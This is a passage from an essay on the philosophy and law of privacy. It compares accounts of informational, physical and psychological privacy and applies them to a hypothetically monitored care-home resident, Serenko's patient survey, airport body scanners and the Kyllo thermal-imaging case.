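Solove, whose breakdown of informational privacy appeared earlier, uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to explain what holds such a cluster together. Wittgenstein said that games have no one feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. O'Hara replies that Wittgenstein was explaining how people can agree about what counts as a game without having a definition. Solove's complaint is that people don't agree about what counts as privacy, so family resemblance does not help him.

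O'Hara also doubts that the concept of privacy is confused. He rewrites Solove's description of the confusion, replacing "privacy" with "taxation". People disagree about whether to tax income, land or cigarettes, and about whether tax is theft, but nobody concludes that we don't know what tax is. In his view, people mostly agree about whether someone has privacy, as a prisoner in solitary confinement does, and argue about whether it is a good thing.

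### Parent: only what others know

Unlike Thomson, Parent thought that privacy is something distinct, but he defined it narrowly. Lee's *W. A. Parent on Privacy* quotes his definition of it as "the condition of not having undocumented personal knowledge about one possessed by others." Personal facts are those that most people in a society choose to reveal only to people close to them, or that the individual is acutely sensitive about. A fact is documented if it belongs to the public record, which includes newspapers, court proceedings and official papers that anyone may inspect.

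Under Parent's definition, a burglar who walks through your house and learns nothing personal has not reduced your privacy. Parent would say it is more accurate to call this trespass. He was impatient with American judges who used "privacy" for cases about contraception and abortion. His definition has the advantage of giving each complaint its own name, so a householder who reports a trespass tells the police more than one who reports an invasion of privacy.

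The definition has awkward results, though, even for facts. Suppose that in 1974 a local newspaper reported that a sixteen-year-old girl had tried to kill herself. Fifty years later a neighbour finds the article in a library and tells the whole street. The newspaper documented the fact, so on Parent's definition she loses no privacy when he finds the article or when he tells the street.

Parent's definition also has trouble with a peeping Tom who watches a woman undress on Monday and again on Tuesday, when he already knows what she looks like. Parent could say that he learns new facts each night, such as that she now has a bruise on her knee, but she has presumably lost something on Tuesday even if he learns nothing new. Her complaint is that he looked at her, and Parent's definition covers only what he found out.

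Knowledge also has to be true, so for Parent, someone who wrongly concludes that you are depressed has not reduced your privacy. On this view, software that guesses your mood would reduce your privacy only when it guesses correctly.

### Gavison and Allen: only access

The access account from earlier is a broader way of treating privacy as one thing. In 1980, the legal scholar Gavison analysed privacy as a question of access to a person and to information about that person. In her terms, others reduce your secrecy when they obtain information about you, your anonymity when they pay attention to you, and your solitude when they come physically near you. Anita Allen's *Uneasy Access* (1988) also defines privacy in three parts, as the inaccessibility of a person, of her mental states and of information about her.

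Philosophers who say that all privacy is limited access still end up with something close to three kinds. Allen's list is nearly the same as the informational, physical and psychological one. The dispute is partly about levels of description, since a house can have both one heating system and seven radiators. Limited access may be what makes something privacy, and the three kinds may be what others gain access to.

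Gavison differs from Thomson in a similar way. She thought the law should perhaps seldom protect privacy when a violation harms no other important interest, so the two might often reach the same result in court. But Gavison thought privacy was a coherent and useful ideal, however often it overlapped with something else.

Gavison's account covers a man who peeps at a woman a second time and learns nothing new, because he pays attention to her again. Mental intrusion is harder for it to explain. Suppose a neighbour plays the same song through the wall until you can't think. He isn't paying attention to you, doesn't come near you and learns nothing about you. If this is a loss of privacy, access must include what reaches a person as well as what others get from them, as Altman thought. But then a car alarm reduces the privacy of everyone on the street, and many people would say it is a noise,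 not a loss of privacy.

### Floridi's student house

In *The ontological interpretation of informational privacy*, Floridi calls the forces that oppose the flow of information in a place "ontological friction". The more friction, the more work it takes to get access to information about someone else. The friction is "ontological" because it depends on what the place and the people in it are like.

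Floridi's example is a house that four students share. If the walls are thin and everyone has good hearing, there is little friction. Each student can then easily learn facts about the others, so the gap between what a student knows about herself and what the others know about her shrinks, and less informational privacy is possible. Locks, separate telephone lines and separate fridges increase the friction. Brick walls increase it only if the students can hear, so friction depends on the people as well as the building.

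Floridi uses the idea to explain why new technology doesn't always reduce privacy. In the nineteenth century, photography and the press made it easier to find out about people, but the growth of big cities made it harder, because people often didn't know their neighbours. Hong Kong businessmen who visited disreputable places in Macau used to switch off their mobile phones, because callers would have heard a different ringing tone and known where they were. Once Macau's tone matched Hong Kong's, they could leave their phones on.

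Floridi then imagines that the walls and furniture turn to glass and the students become mind-readers. Friction almost disappears, and informational privacy becomes virtually impossible.

In 2008, the philosopher Herman Tavani argued that an adequate theory of informational privacy should distinguish it from other kinds, including psychological privacy, and should distinguish a loss of privacy from a violation. He objected that Floridi's theory did neither explicitly.

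The glass house shows why the first objection matters. One change lets the students see each other undress and the other lets them read each other's thoughts, and Floridi treats both as a fall in friction. Curtains would help only with the first. Suppose instead that the walls are brick again, the telepathy is gone, and one student spends every evening telling another that her religion is nonsense. The listener doesn't reply. No information about her has flowed, so friction has not changed, yet she might feel she has less privacy than before.

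Floridi can fairly answer that he was explaining only informational privacy. He would then not have to address the lecture on religion, but he would still have to say whether the mind-readers come under informational privacy, another kind, or both.

The second objection applies to Macnish's passer-by and spy. If both learn the same things about the couple, the gap has closed by the same amount in each case, and the theory needs something besides friction to explain why only the spy did wrong.

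Floridi makes the broader claim that people consist of their information, and that a breach of informational privacy is therefore a form of aggression towards their identity. This might bring physical and psychological privacy under informational privacy, but only for someone who accepts his view of what a person is.

### Information as a layer

Koops and colleagues, whose grid has eight types of privacy, and the Dutch legal scholar Peter Blok deal with the overlap differently, by treating informational privacy as a layer over the other types. Someone may touch your body or read your blood tests. They may enter your home or find out what is in your medicine cabinet. In each pair, the second loss of privacy is informational, but it concerns the same part of your life as the first.

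On this view, the list "informational, physical and psychological" mixes two kinds of category. The body and the mind are parts of a person's life, while information is something others may have about either. This supports Koops and colleagues' complaint about the concentration on information, because the underlying types of privacy still need protection.

Mental exposure overlaps heavily with informational privacy because it concerns information about the mind, while mental intrusion affects the mind itself. Physical privacy is harder to divide this way. A stranger who sees you undressed gets information about your body, but his looking feels more like touching you than like reading your blood test. This is why the definition of physical privacy includes direct observation.

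Some facts, such as a customer number or a date of birth, do not seem to belong to any particular part of a person's life. Koops and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that informational privacy does not coincide with the eight types it overlaps.

### Eight cases without machines

If the three kinds are separate, a person should be able to lose any of them and keep the others. Each can be lost or kept, which makes eight combinations. Every case in the table involves only people, to avoid arguments about cameras or software.

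| Informational | Physical | Psychological | Case | Who might dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Kept | A woman reads in her room with the door shut, and nobody asks after her. | Altman, if she would rather have company |
| Lost | Kept | Kept | A thief steals a man's medical file from the surgery and reads that he once broke his hip. | Hardly anyone |
| Kept | Lost | Kept | A man walks into a pitch-dark bedroom where a guest is asleep, stands there and leaves. | Parent, who would call it another wrong |
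| Kept | Kept | Lost | An aunt questions her nephew about his faith all through a long walk, and gets nothing out of him. | Parent, and anyone who would call it harassment |
| Lost | Lost | Kept | A neighbour watches a man sunbathing naked behind a fence and sees the scar from his heart operation. The man never finds out. | Parent, over the physical loss |
| Lost | Kept | Lost | A boy finds his sister's diary and reads it aloud to her through her bedroom door. | Those who see one loss under two names |
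| Kept | Lost | Lost | A guard shakes a prisoner awake every hour of the night and asks him nothing. | Parent, and anyone who would call it only cruelty |
| Lost | Lost | Lost | Police strip-search a woman and question her until she tells them about an affair. | Hardly anyone |

The man in the dark bedroom does learn that the guest was in bed at three in the morning. By Parent's definition, though, this isn't personal information, because most people don't hide the fact that they sleep at night.

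That leaves Parent's claim that the man has only trespassed. But if the guest is staying with her sister and the man is her brother-in-law, who owns the house, he has not trespassed in any ordinary sense. Thomson would have trouble with this case too, because the guest owns nothing in the room except her suitcase, and in the dark he hasn't touched her, looked at her or listened to her.

Thomson could reply that the host lent the guest the room and, with it, the right to keep him out. Lever notes that tenants have such a right against their landlords, since ownership is a bundle of rights that people can split up. But a guest has no lease, and the obvious reason to think she has a tenant's right is that people should be able to sleep without somebody standing over them. If so, privacy explains the property right, and Thomson is wrong to explain privacy in terms of property.

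Thomson has similar trouble with the medical file, since it belongs to the surgery and not to the patient. The patient has clearly lost informational privacy, but the case is purely informational only if the file contains only facts like his broken hip. If it also records that he is afraid of dying, the thief has exposed his mind, and the case becomes one of psychological privacy.

The aunt's questions are the most doubtful case in the table. Some people would say that she is a nuisance but that her nephew has kept his privacy, because he has kept his thoughts to himself. Parent would have to agree. Gavison need not, because the aunt pays him a great deal of attention. Scanlon's dinner party gives another reason to count the questions as a loss of privacy. A guest who asks what people earn breaks a convention even if everyone changes the subject, which suggests that a question can violate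 privacy without being answered.

The diary case is different because nobody denies that the sister has lost privacy. The question is whether she has lost one thing or two. Her brother now knows what she thinks, which is both an informational loss and mental exposure. If he had read the diary silently and put it back, those would be two descriptions of one event. But reading it aloud also makes her listen to her private thoughts in his voice, which would upset her even if he had already known every word.

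Successful mental exposure always reduces informational privacy too, so both rows in which someone loses psychological privacy but keeps informational privacy depend on mental intrusion. If intrusion doesn't count as a loss of privacy, those rows are empty, apart from failed attempts to read a mind. Psychological privacy would then be the part of informational privacy that concerns the mind.

Being able to lose one sort of privacy without losing another also doesn't make them different kinds. A thief can steal your medical file and leave your bank statements, but few people think medical and financial privacy differ as much as a stolen file and a stranger in the bedroom. The three kinds are worth separating because the victims need different things. The patient needs the thief to return the file and keep quiet about it, the guest needs a bolt on the door, and the nephew needs his aunt to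 stop talking.

### Three senses of "independent"

The table tests conceptual independence, which is whether one kind of loss can occur without another. The three kinds are not causally independent, because in ordinary life one loss tends to bring about another. Serenko describes emergency departments where open bays and poor soundproofing give patients little physical privacy, so strangers can overhear what is wrong with them. Someone under relentless questioning may also give in and answer. These causal links do not make the three kinds of privacy the same.

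Statistical independence concerns whether people who have more of one kind of privacy also tend to have more of another. Serenko's survey of patients comes closest to testing this. Between October and December 2010, she gave a paper questionnaire to 100 people, who were staff and students at Lakehead University in Canada or people she knew. Three-quarters were women, three-quarters had a degree, and their average age was 36. Most answered about their family doctor. On average they had been with the doctor for 13 years, so the survey probably missed many patients who had left a doctor over a problem.

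For each kind of privacy, the questionnaire had detailed statements and a few summary statements. It also had six statements about privacy overall, such as "My doctor ensures my privacy very well." Serenko fitted a statistical model to see how well the three summary scores predicted the overall score. The model gives each kind a path coefficient, which measures how strongly that kind is associated with overall privacy when the other two are held constant. A coefficient of 0 means no link. She also reported plain correlations, which don't hold the other two kinds constant.

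| Summary score | Path coefficient to overall privacy | Correlation with overall privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Physical | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Psychological | 0.04 (not statistically significant) | 0.29 |

Together the scores accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in overall privacy, and the psychological score contributed almost nothing. Serenko concluded that patients judge their privacy by how the doctor handles information and, to a lesser extent, by the physical setting. She suggested that they expect to give up some of their personal values at the doctor's. She advised policymakers to address informational privacy first, then physical privacy.

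The result doesn't count against psychological privacy, because the questionnaire didn't measure it. Under psychological privacy, Serenko combined respect for the patient's values with a say in decisions, but in her model the psychological summary score depended almost entirely on decisions (the path coefficient was 0.69 for decisions and a non-significant 0.05 for values). So the survey mostly found that patients, like many philosophers, don't think of having a say in their treatment as privacy.

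The wording of the statements may have contributed. Both summary statements about physical privacy contain the word "privacy", as does one of the three about information. The two psychological statements don't use the word and are about whether patients remain true to their values and take part in decisions. People who have just agreed that they feel "a sense of privacy" in the doctor's office are likely to agree that they have privacy overall.

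Serenko's own correlations also suggest that values matter more than the model implies. The four detailed statements about values, such as whether the doctor questions them, had a correlation of 0.60 with overall privacy, not far below the figure for physical privacy. The model doesn't show this because it lets values affect overall privacy only through the two summary statements. Some of the correlation may come from patients who like their doctor and agree with everything, but the same is true of the other scores.

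The survey gives some reason to doubt that what Serenko called psychological privacy is part of privacy as patients use the word, but no reason to think it is the same thing as informational or physical privacy. The psychological summary score had a correlation of only 0.24 with the informational score and 0.31 with the physical score, while those two had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. If anything, the psychological statements measured something separate.

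High correlations wouldn't have shown that the kinds are the same, either. The scores for how the doctor collects information and how he keeps it correlated at 0.86, more strongly than any two of the three kinds did. Yet a doctor can ask tactful questions and then leave the notes on a train. The two scores correlate because patients who trust him to ask questions also tend to trust him to look after the notes.

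*Patients' perceptions of privacy and their outcomes in healthcare* (Serenko and Fan, 2013) reported the same pattern among 129 Canadian health-care users, again with no effect from psychological privacy. The 129 may include the original 100, so this may not be a separate test. Serenko suggested repeating the survey in other cities and with more negatively worded statements, because people may notice privacy most when they lose it.

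Later researchers have used the three categories but varied their contents. Nyaga et al. (2021) drew on them for a study of patients and counted physicians' respect for patients' emotional well-being as an aspect of privacy.

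## Why does each kind of privacy matter?

People can lose one kind of privacy and keep another, but that doesn't show that each kind is worth having. Philosophers, judges and psychologists have usually defended privacy as if it were one thing, but most of their arguments fit one kind much better than the others. For example, a good reason for keeping a man's medical file confidential may be no reason not to watch him in the bath.

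### Informational privacy and other people

*Why privacy is important*, a 1975 paper by the philosopher James Rachels, begins with people who have something to hide. The chess champion Bobby Fischer would be at a disadvantage if he couldn't analyse an adjourned game without his opponent learning the results. Others only want to avoid embarrassment, like a husband in a John Barth novel whose wife is invited to spy on him while he thinks he is alone.

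Rachels also wanted to explain why people mind strangers knowing harmless things about them. He argued that we need control over who knows what about us to have different relationships with different people. A woman might tell her sister that she is sick of her job and tell her manager that the report will be ready on Friday. If both of them knew everything, she would find it hard to be a sister to one and an employee to the other.

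The legal philosopher Charles Fried had made a bolder claim. He thought that intimacy consists in sharing information one has a right to keep to oneself, so privacy gives people the "moral capital" they spend on friendship and love. Kang's *Information Privacy In Cyberspace* explains that, in this theory, we owe everyone basic respect, but friendship and love require something more. For Fried, that includes sharing secrets, so someone whose secrets were all public would have little left to give a friend or lover.

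Reiman (1995), in *Driving to the Panopticon*, replies that intimacy depends on how much people care about each other, not on how much they know about each other. A couple can be very close before they have exchanged many secrets, and people tell private things to a priest, a psychiatrist or a stranger on an aeroplane without becoming intimate with them.

Kang sides with Reiman, and the objection does seem to defeat Fried's argument. It is less effective against Rachels, who needs only the weaker claim that different relationships call for different knowledge. Reiman's examples even support Rachels. People confess to a priest because he won't repeat what they say, and to a stranger on a plane because he doesn't know their neighbours.

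### The German census

Relationships don't explain why people worry about what officials know, since few people want a personal relationship with officials. The best argument for privacy from officials is in the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, a case about a census.

The 1983 Census Act required people to state, among other things, their religious affiliation, their main source of income, how they travelled to work and how long it took. Anyone who refused could be fined. The Act also let officials compare the answers with the civil registers and pass individual records, without names, to ministries and local councils.

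The court began with computers, which now let officials keep facts indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with facts from elsewhere into an almost complete profile. The person concerned had little chance to check it. The judges argued that people who can't tell what others know about them can't plan or decide freely. Someone who thinks the authorities will record who attends a demonstration, for example, may stay at home. That harms both her and democracy, which depends on citizens taking part.

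From this the court derived a right to "informational self-determination", a person's authority to decide, in principle, whether their personal data is disclosed and how it is used. It added that nobody could assume any longer that a piece of data was insignificant, because its importance depends on what it is used for and combined with. For example, the time you spend on the bus reveals little until someone combines it with your address and your employer's.

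The judges said the right has limits because personal information reflects social life and so doesn't belong only to the person it describes. The state may demand it if there is an overriding public interest and a clear law limits the demand to what is necessary. The judges accepted the census questions, provided that lawmakers added safeguards, but struck down the rules on comparing answers with the registers and passing records to ministries and councils.

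Some of the complainants also argued that questions about their housing violated the constitutional right to the inviolability of the home, but the court disagreed. That right stops officials from entering a home or installing listening devices in it, but it doesn't apply to information they get without doing either. The argument about self-determination therefore did not add to the protection of the home's privacy, which a different right already protected.

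### Does privacy help people to deceive?

In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), the legal scholar Richard Posner points out that people often hide facts in order to mislead. A worker conceals a serious illness from his employer, and a man doesn't tell his fiancée that he is sterile. Posner says that we don't let sellers lie about their goods, and that people "sell" themselves too. On this view, showing different people different faces, as Rachels wants us to be able to do, can mean hiding a defect from some of them.

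The objection is strong when somebody is about to rely on the hidden fact. The fiancée has a good claim to know, but her fiancé's neighbours and bank don't. Posner would let people find out much more. He thinks casual prying is a sensible way of choosing friends, and that gossip columns inform ordinary readers about opportunities and dangers. He also doubts that many people care about hiding harmless facts, since they happily talk about themselves to strangers on planes and ski lifts. But someone who enjoys telling a stranger about their divorce may still mind finding that he already knows.

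Posner and the German judges are closer on the census than one might expect. Posner says that officials shouldn't have to pay people for their answers, partly because answering is a small burden when the government keeps the answers from creditors and tax collectors. The German court made this kind of confidentiality a constitutional condition of the census.

Posner also protects private conversation. If C could listen whenever A talked to B, A would choose his words so carefully that C would soon learn very little, and A and B could no longer talk freely. He exempts nudity as well, because someone who doesn't want strangers to see her naked isn't deceiving anybody, and he would protect the inside of the home for similar reasons.

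In a later essay, *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner imagines that someone secretly takes nude photographs of a woman, and that a stranger in a remote country sees them before they are destroyed. She suffers no practical harm, but finding out might distress her, and Posner accepts that distress is a harm. He can't say why people feel this way, and calls it a brute fact about their psychology. So his objection doesn't apply to physical privacy, but his theory doesn't explain why physical privacy matters.

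### Physical privacy and the body

Rachels's and Fried's arguments don't explain it either. As Reiman notes, a peeping Tom who watches you shower for a second night may learn nothing new, so there may be no secret to share with some people and keep from others.

Fried's idea that privacy is something to give away does work for the bedroom, where people want to decide who may come in. It doesn't work for the toilet. Reiman observes that there most of us have no wish to choose an audience and simply want there not to be one. (This is one of his reasons for leaving control out of the definition of privacy.)

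Reiman explains privacy as a social ritual by which people show one another that each of them owns himself, his body and his thoughts. For example, a nurse who has washed the same patient every morning for a month still knocks and covers the parts of him that she isn't washing. She has nothing left to find out, but she is treating his body as his own. Reiman says that privacy is generally missing from monasteries, armies and madhouses, where people are supposed to belong to some larger whole or purpose.

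This makes sense of the peeping Tom whose victim never notices. He doesn't damage her reputation or her freedom, but Reiman says he treats her with contempt, as people can when they insult someone behind her back. Reiman also argues that someone who knows she can never withdraw from view gradually stops thinking of herself as her own. This second claim is about cause and effect and needs evidence that Reiman doesn't give, whereas the first can be right even if being watched doesn't change the victim.

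Reiman's view can allow for different customs about nakedness. Nudists aren't insulted when other nudists look at them, but insults can be real even though they depend on custom, as when a word is insulting in one country and harmless in another. Thomson, who traced such wrongs to rights over the person, might object that Reiman has simply rediscovered self-ownership. Reiman would reply that people come to see themselves as self-owners partly because others leave them alone.

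Physical privacy also gives people time alone. At home, as Posner says, you can dress and behave as you like without considering the effect on anyone else. The value of solitude differs from that of the nurse's good manners, because solitude is useful even among people who would never insult you. Most parents of small children, for example, love them and would still like half an hour alone.

Altman's point that people can have too much privacy applies to solitude as well. In *Gender and Privacy in Cyberspace*, Anita Allen looks back on her book *Uneasy Access* and its slogan that women have had "too much of the wrong kinds of privacy". Women were confined to the home and held to standards of modesty and reserve, but they had too few chances for restorative solitude and for making their own decisions. A mother who spent all day indoors with four children was secluded from the world but hardly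 ever alone.

### The closed front door

Catharine MacKinnon, an American feminist legal scholar, argued in 1989 that privacy can silence women and cover up abuse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary. If the law stays out of the home, it leaves a wife unprotected from a violent husband. Reiman, who defends privacy, concedes that the privacy of the family has often hidden the abuse of women and children.

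MacKinnon extends the criticism to decisional privacy. *Roe v. Wade* protected abortion as a private choice, and the Supreme Court later decided, in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), that the state did not have to pay for abortions for poor women. MacKinnon connects the two decisions, because if the choice is private, the government can say that helping is none of its business.

Allen replies that women don't have to accept the forms of privacy they had in the past. They can get rid of confinement and keep, or finally obtain, rooms of their own and control over their own decisions. When women were excluded from voting, the remedy was to let them vote. MacKinnon's defenders answer that privacy is different because it protects whoever is already stronger inside the house, and giving everyone more of it wouldn't change that.

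MacKinnon's objection is a good argument against treating the privacy of a household as if it belonged equally to everyone in it. A closed front door keeps out the neighbours and the police, but it doesn't keep a husband out of his wife's bedroom. Yet a woman whose husband hits her or reads her letters has lost a great deal of her own privacy, and describing what he does to her body as unwanted access uses the idea of physical privacy against him. The objection therefore applies to the privacy of shared territory and doesn't undermine a person's claim to her own body.

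The objection also applies to informational privacy, because abuse can continue when nobody outside knows about it. *MeToo and ShoutYourAbortion*, an article about two campaigns in which women spoke publicly about sexual assault and abortion, defends a version of MacKinnon's view that we should "explode the private sphere", and finds no real conflict between this and the view that privacy is valuable for women. That seems right, at least about information. Rachels wanted people to choose whom they tell, and a woman who tells everyone about an assault is making that choice, even though she breaks a rule against discussing such things that protected someone else.

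### Psychological privacy and dignity

Warren and Brandeis based the right to privacy on an "inviolate personality", and they presented this right as the next step in a long legal development. The law at first punished only blows, then also threats of blows, and later gave people a remedy against noise, smells and smoke. It was gradually coming to protect sensations and feelings as well as bodies. Noise is closer to mental intrusion than anything in Warren and Brandeis's own proposal, which was mostly about publication.

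Edward Bloustein, a legal scholar, read the phrase as a claim about human dignity. His *Privacy as an aspect of human dignity* replied to Prosser, who thought the law of intrusion existed to compensate people for mental distress and was puzzled that courts gave damages to people who hadn't suffered serious mental harm. A chapter of *The internet revolution and Jewish law* explains that this did not puzzle Bloustein, because if the wrong is an offence against dignity, the victim doesn't have to show serious mental harm to prove it.

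Bloustein's argument is too general to be a good defence of psychological privacy, though. He says that a man has less dignity if others may enter his home, overhear his conversations or watch his family life whenever they like. That argument applies about equally to every kind of privacy, so it doesn't explain why the mind needs protection when nobody has entered, overheard or watched anything they shouldn't have.

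He comes closer when he describes a man forced to live every minute among other people, with all his thoughts and desires open to them. Because this man's opinions are public, they tend to conform to accepted ones, and his feelings lose their "unique personal warmth". Reiman goes further, arguing that people who expect others to judge them act in safe ways, and that always acting in safe ways leads them to think and feel in safe ways too. He quotes a remark attributed to Pascal, that if you kneel and move your lips in prayer you will believe. He calls this risk the most speculative of those he discusses, and experiments would be needed to show whether it happens.

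### Jourard's private place

The psychologist Sidney Jourard offered a more practical argument in *Some Psychological Aspects of Privacy* (1966). Everyone has roles to play, such as father, employee or good neighbour. If a man is unhappy in his roles and says so, other people will punish him by avoiding him or declaring him mentally ill. If he hides his unhappiness and keeps playing his roles, Jourard thinks the man may eventually break down. Jourard asks whether there is a third option.

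His answer is a "private place", which nobody may enter without an invitation. It can be a room, a cabin or a group of friends who share one's values. A person can say and do what he likes there without fear of punishment, and he needn't feel guilty about behaving differently in public.

Jourard values concealment from most people because it makes honesty possible with a few, or with oneself. He reports that people in therapy groups gradually drop their façades, but only if they feel sure that nobody will repeat their words outside the group. He also thinks that some people take privacy too far, hiding their feelings so thoroughly that they no longer recognise them.

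Jourard relied on research into what people disclose to each other and on his experience as a psychotherapist. This is reasonable support for the claim that people speak more freely when they trust their listeners, but poor support for some of his larger claims, such as that playing a role too faithfully can lead to infections and heart attacks. His patients came to him because they were in trouble, so he would have seen few people who conformed all their lives and were perfectly well.

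Even without the medical claims, most people know the relief he describes. A shop assistant who has smiled at customers for eight hours wants to go home and stop controlling her expression. Rachels's argument doesn't quite cover this, because the assistant may have nothing to tell anybody. Reiman's argument about the body doesn't cover it either, since nobody in the shop touched her or saw her undressed.

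Posner's objection has some force here, but less than it has against secrets about health or money. Someone who marries for money and pretends to be in love misleads his wife about something she relies on. The shop assistant misleads customers about her mood, which makes no difference to what they are buying. Posner's defence of private conversation also applies to faces. If everyone could read feelings from faces, people would guard their expressions, and observers would soon learn less from them. The complaint about deception does not apply to mental intrusion, because the person who suffers it may not be hiding anything.

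Jourard also argued that hospitals, prisons, barracks and boarding schools deprive people of privacy as a matter of policy, because people are easier to control when they can always be seen. In his account, the staff take no interest in what an inmate thinks or feels unless they disapprove of it, and the inmate becomes a "warm body" that must be no trouble. Few care homes set out to do this, but a home that measures its residents' moods in order to correct them is taking the kind of interest in feelings that Jourard feared.

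### What Mrs Pugh stands to lose

Suppose the log from Mrs Pugh's bedroom leaks, and her daughter and her friend Mr Lacey both read it. Mrs Pugh has told her daughter that she sleeps well, because her daughter worries. She has told Mr Lacey about her two falls as a funny story. Now her daughter knows about the falls and Mr Lacey knows about the bad nights, so Mrs Pugh can no longer reassure her daughter and keep things light with Mr Lacey. If she doesn't know who else has a copy, the German court's argument also applies, and she may lie awake needing the toilet because she doesn't want another entry at 3 a.m.

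Posner would take the daughter's side, and he would be partly right. If she is deciding whether her mother can safely stay with her for a week without help, she needs to know about the falls, but not what time her mother went to bed every night since March.

Now suppose the log is secure, but two of the night staff watch the live picture while Mrs Pugh undresses. They help her to wash every Thursday, so they learn nothing new, and they keep no recording. Rachels and the German judges can't say much about what is wrong with this, but Reiman can. When the carers wash her, they look at her because she needs help. When they watch the screen, they look because they can, as if her body belonged to the home. If she finds out, she may start to wonder whether her body is her own.

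MacKinnon's objection also applies here, since a closed bedroom door could hide a carer who is rough with Mrs Pugh. That is a reason to give her a way to call for help and to have someone independent visit and ask how she is, but not a reason for the night staff to watch her undress.

Finally, suppose nobody leaks anything and nobody watches. The unit still estimates Mrs Pugh's mood, and she has noticed that whenever she is gloomy, cheerful music starts or somebody comes in to cheer her up. So she smiles at the unit, even on the anniversary of her husband's death, when she would rather cry. The staff see no more of her body than before, and they know less about her feelings, because the score now reflects how well she can smile. But her bedroom was the one place where she didn't have to put on a face for anybody, and now she has to do it there too.

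## Can a sensor invade the body or the home without collecting personal data?

The night staff who watched Mrs Pugh undress recorded nothing and learned nothing new, but she still lost physical privacy. A sensor can likewise invade someone's body or home without collecting personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Devices differ in what they detect, what they keep and who can look, and improving one of these can leave the others as bad as before. Some devices produce personal data without showing anyone a body or a room.

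### Airport body scanners

Airport staff use body scanners to find things a metal detector would miss, such as a bag of powder taped to a thigh. Early American machines used either weak X-rays or millimetre waves, which are very short radio waves. Both pass through clothes and bounce off skin, and a computer builds a picture from the reflections. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for TSA Whole Body Imaging* (2008), the picture shows the surface of the whole body and any objects on it, but nothing inside the body.

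The image showed the passenger more or less naked, so the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, arranged that nobody could see both the image and the passenger. One officer stood beside the passenger while another viewed the image in a room elsewhere. A filter blurred the image, and according to International Airport Review's *The role of imaging technology*, the system deleted it once the officer had cleared the passenger.

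These measures greatly improved informational privacy, because the officer in the other room couldn't tell whose body it was and there was no picture to leak afterwards. They did much less for physical privacy, because a stranger was still looking under your clothes. Anonymity does help, since most people would mind more if the officer could also see their face. But it doesn't excuse the intrusion, just as a man watching customers through a hole in a changing-room wall invades their privacy even if he doesn't know their names.

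Passengers also had to trust the settings. The TSA wrote on its blog that its laboratory machines had to be able to store and print images for testing, but that the machines in airports did not store them. In a reply to Congress, the agency said that the blurring filter was already in place when a machine arrived and that airport operators couldn't change it. Only a few of the agency's technology staff and the manufacturers' technicians could change the privacy settings. On the control account of privacy, passengers had lost some privacy to those people even if none of them ever touched a setting. US law didn't require remote viewing either. The Congressional Research Service's *Airport Body Scanners* describes it as voluntary on the TSA's part.

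The TSA then replaced the officer in the other room with software called automated target recognition, which checks the scan for anything unusual and marks the place on a drawing of a person. In September 2010 the TSA (2010) was very interested in this software but said that it didn't yet meet the agency's screening requirements. Tests on the millimetre-wave machines began in February 2011, and the software is now in use. According to the TSA, the drawing is the same for all passengers, and if there is no alarm the screen shows only the word "OK".

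With this software, the machine still scans the passenger's body, but nobody sees it. Someone who thinks, like Anita Allen, that privacy includes being inaccessible to surveillance devices can say that the passenger still loses physical privacy. But it is hard to see what that loss amounts to if nobody sees or keeps the scan.

The drawing can still reduce a passenger's privacy. If a man is wearing a colostomy bag and the software marks his stomach, the officer beside him learns that something is under his shirt, and will probably ask what it is and pat him down. The man loses some physical privacy through the pat-down and some informational privacy when he explains the bag.

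### Heat from a garage roof

At 3.20 one morning in January 1992, a federal agent named William Elliott and another man pointed a thermal imager from a car at a building in Florence, Oregon. Elliott suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home there. Indoor growing usually requires high-intensity lamps, which give off a lot of heat. The imager measures infrared radiation, which almost every object emits, and shows hot surfaces as white and cool ones as black.

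The scan took a few minutes and showed that the roof over Kyllo's garage and one of his side walls were hotter than the rest of his home and much hotter than his neighbours' homes. The agents used this result, his utility bills and tips from informants to get a search warrant, and they found more than 100 plants.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. The agents had no warrant when they made the scan, so the courts had to decide whether it was a search. According to the full opinion on FindLaw, the trial judge thought the device was harmless and found that it emitted no rays, could not penetrate walls or windows, and showed no people or activity inside.

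In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a thermal scan of a home was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that police search a home when they use technology to learn anything about its interior that they could otherwise have learned only by physically entering, at least if the public doesn't generally use that technology.

The government argued that the imager had picked up only heat radiating from the outside of the house. Scalia replied that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound that has left the building. The court had already ruled in *Katz v. United States* (1967) that police who bugged the outside of a telephone booth had searched it.

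The government also argued that the scan revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that in the home "all details are intimate details." An officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only the rug in the hall has still searched the house. Scalia also thought that a rule protecting only intimate details would be useless to the police, who can't know in advance what a device will show. A crude imager might reveal when "the lady of the house" takes her nightly sauna and bath, while a sophisticated one might reveal only that somebody left a cupboard light on.

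Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that the agents had measured the outside of a house and inferred the rest, and that inference isn't a search. He said that heat enters the public domain when it leaves a building, like the smell of cooking, and that a neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof. Under the majority's rule, he said, an officer would be guilty of an illegal search if he used an infrared camera to watch a man carry a pizza into a house at night and concluded that someone inside liked pizza.

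Scalia replied that a radar that works through walls also produces signals that somebody has to interpret, so if inference excused a search, it would excuse the use of that radar. This seems right, and it matters for sensing systems generally, since nearly all of them depend on inference.

Stevens proposed testing instead whether a device gives its user the equivalent of being in the room. The thermal imager didn't, because it showed only that some surfaces were warmer than others. Scalia countered with Stevens's own earlier remark that a bathtub is less private when the plumber is there, even if his back is turned.

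The agents certainly reduced Kyllo's informational privacy, because they learned something about what he was doing at home. It is less clear whether they reduced his physical privacy, since nobody entered, touched anything or saw him. The majority still treated the scan as an invasion of the home, because it gave police information they could otherwise have obtained only by going inside. The German judges in the census case treated informational and physical privacy separately, and by their standard a scan from across the street might not affect the home at all.

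### Wi-Fi that recognises a walk

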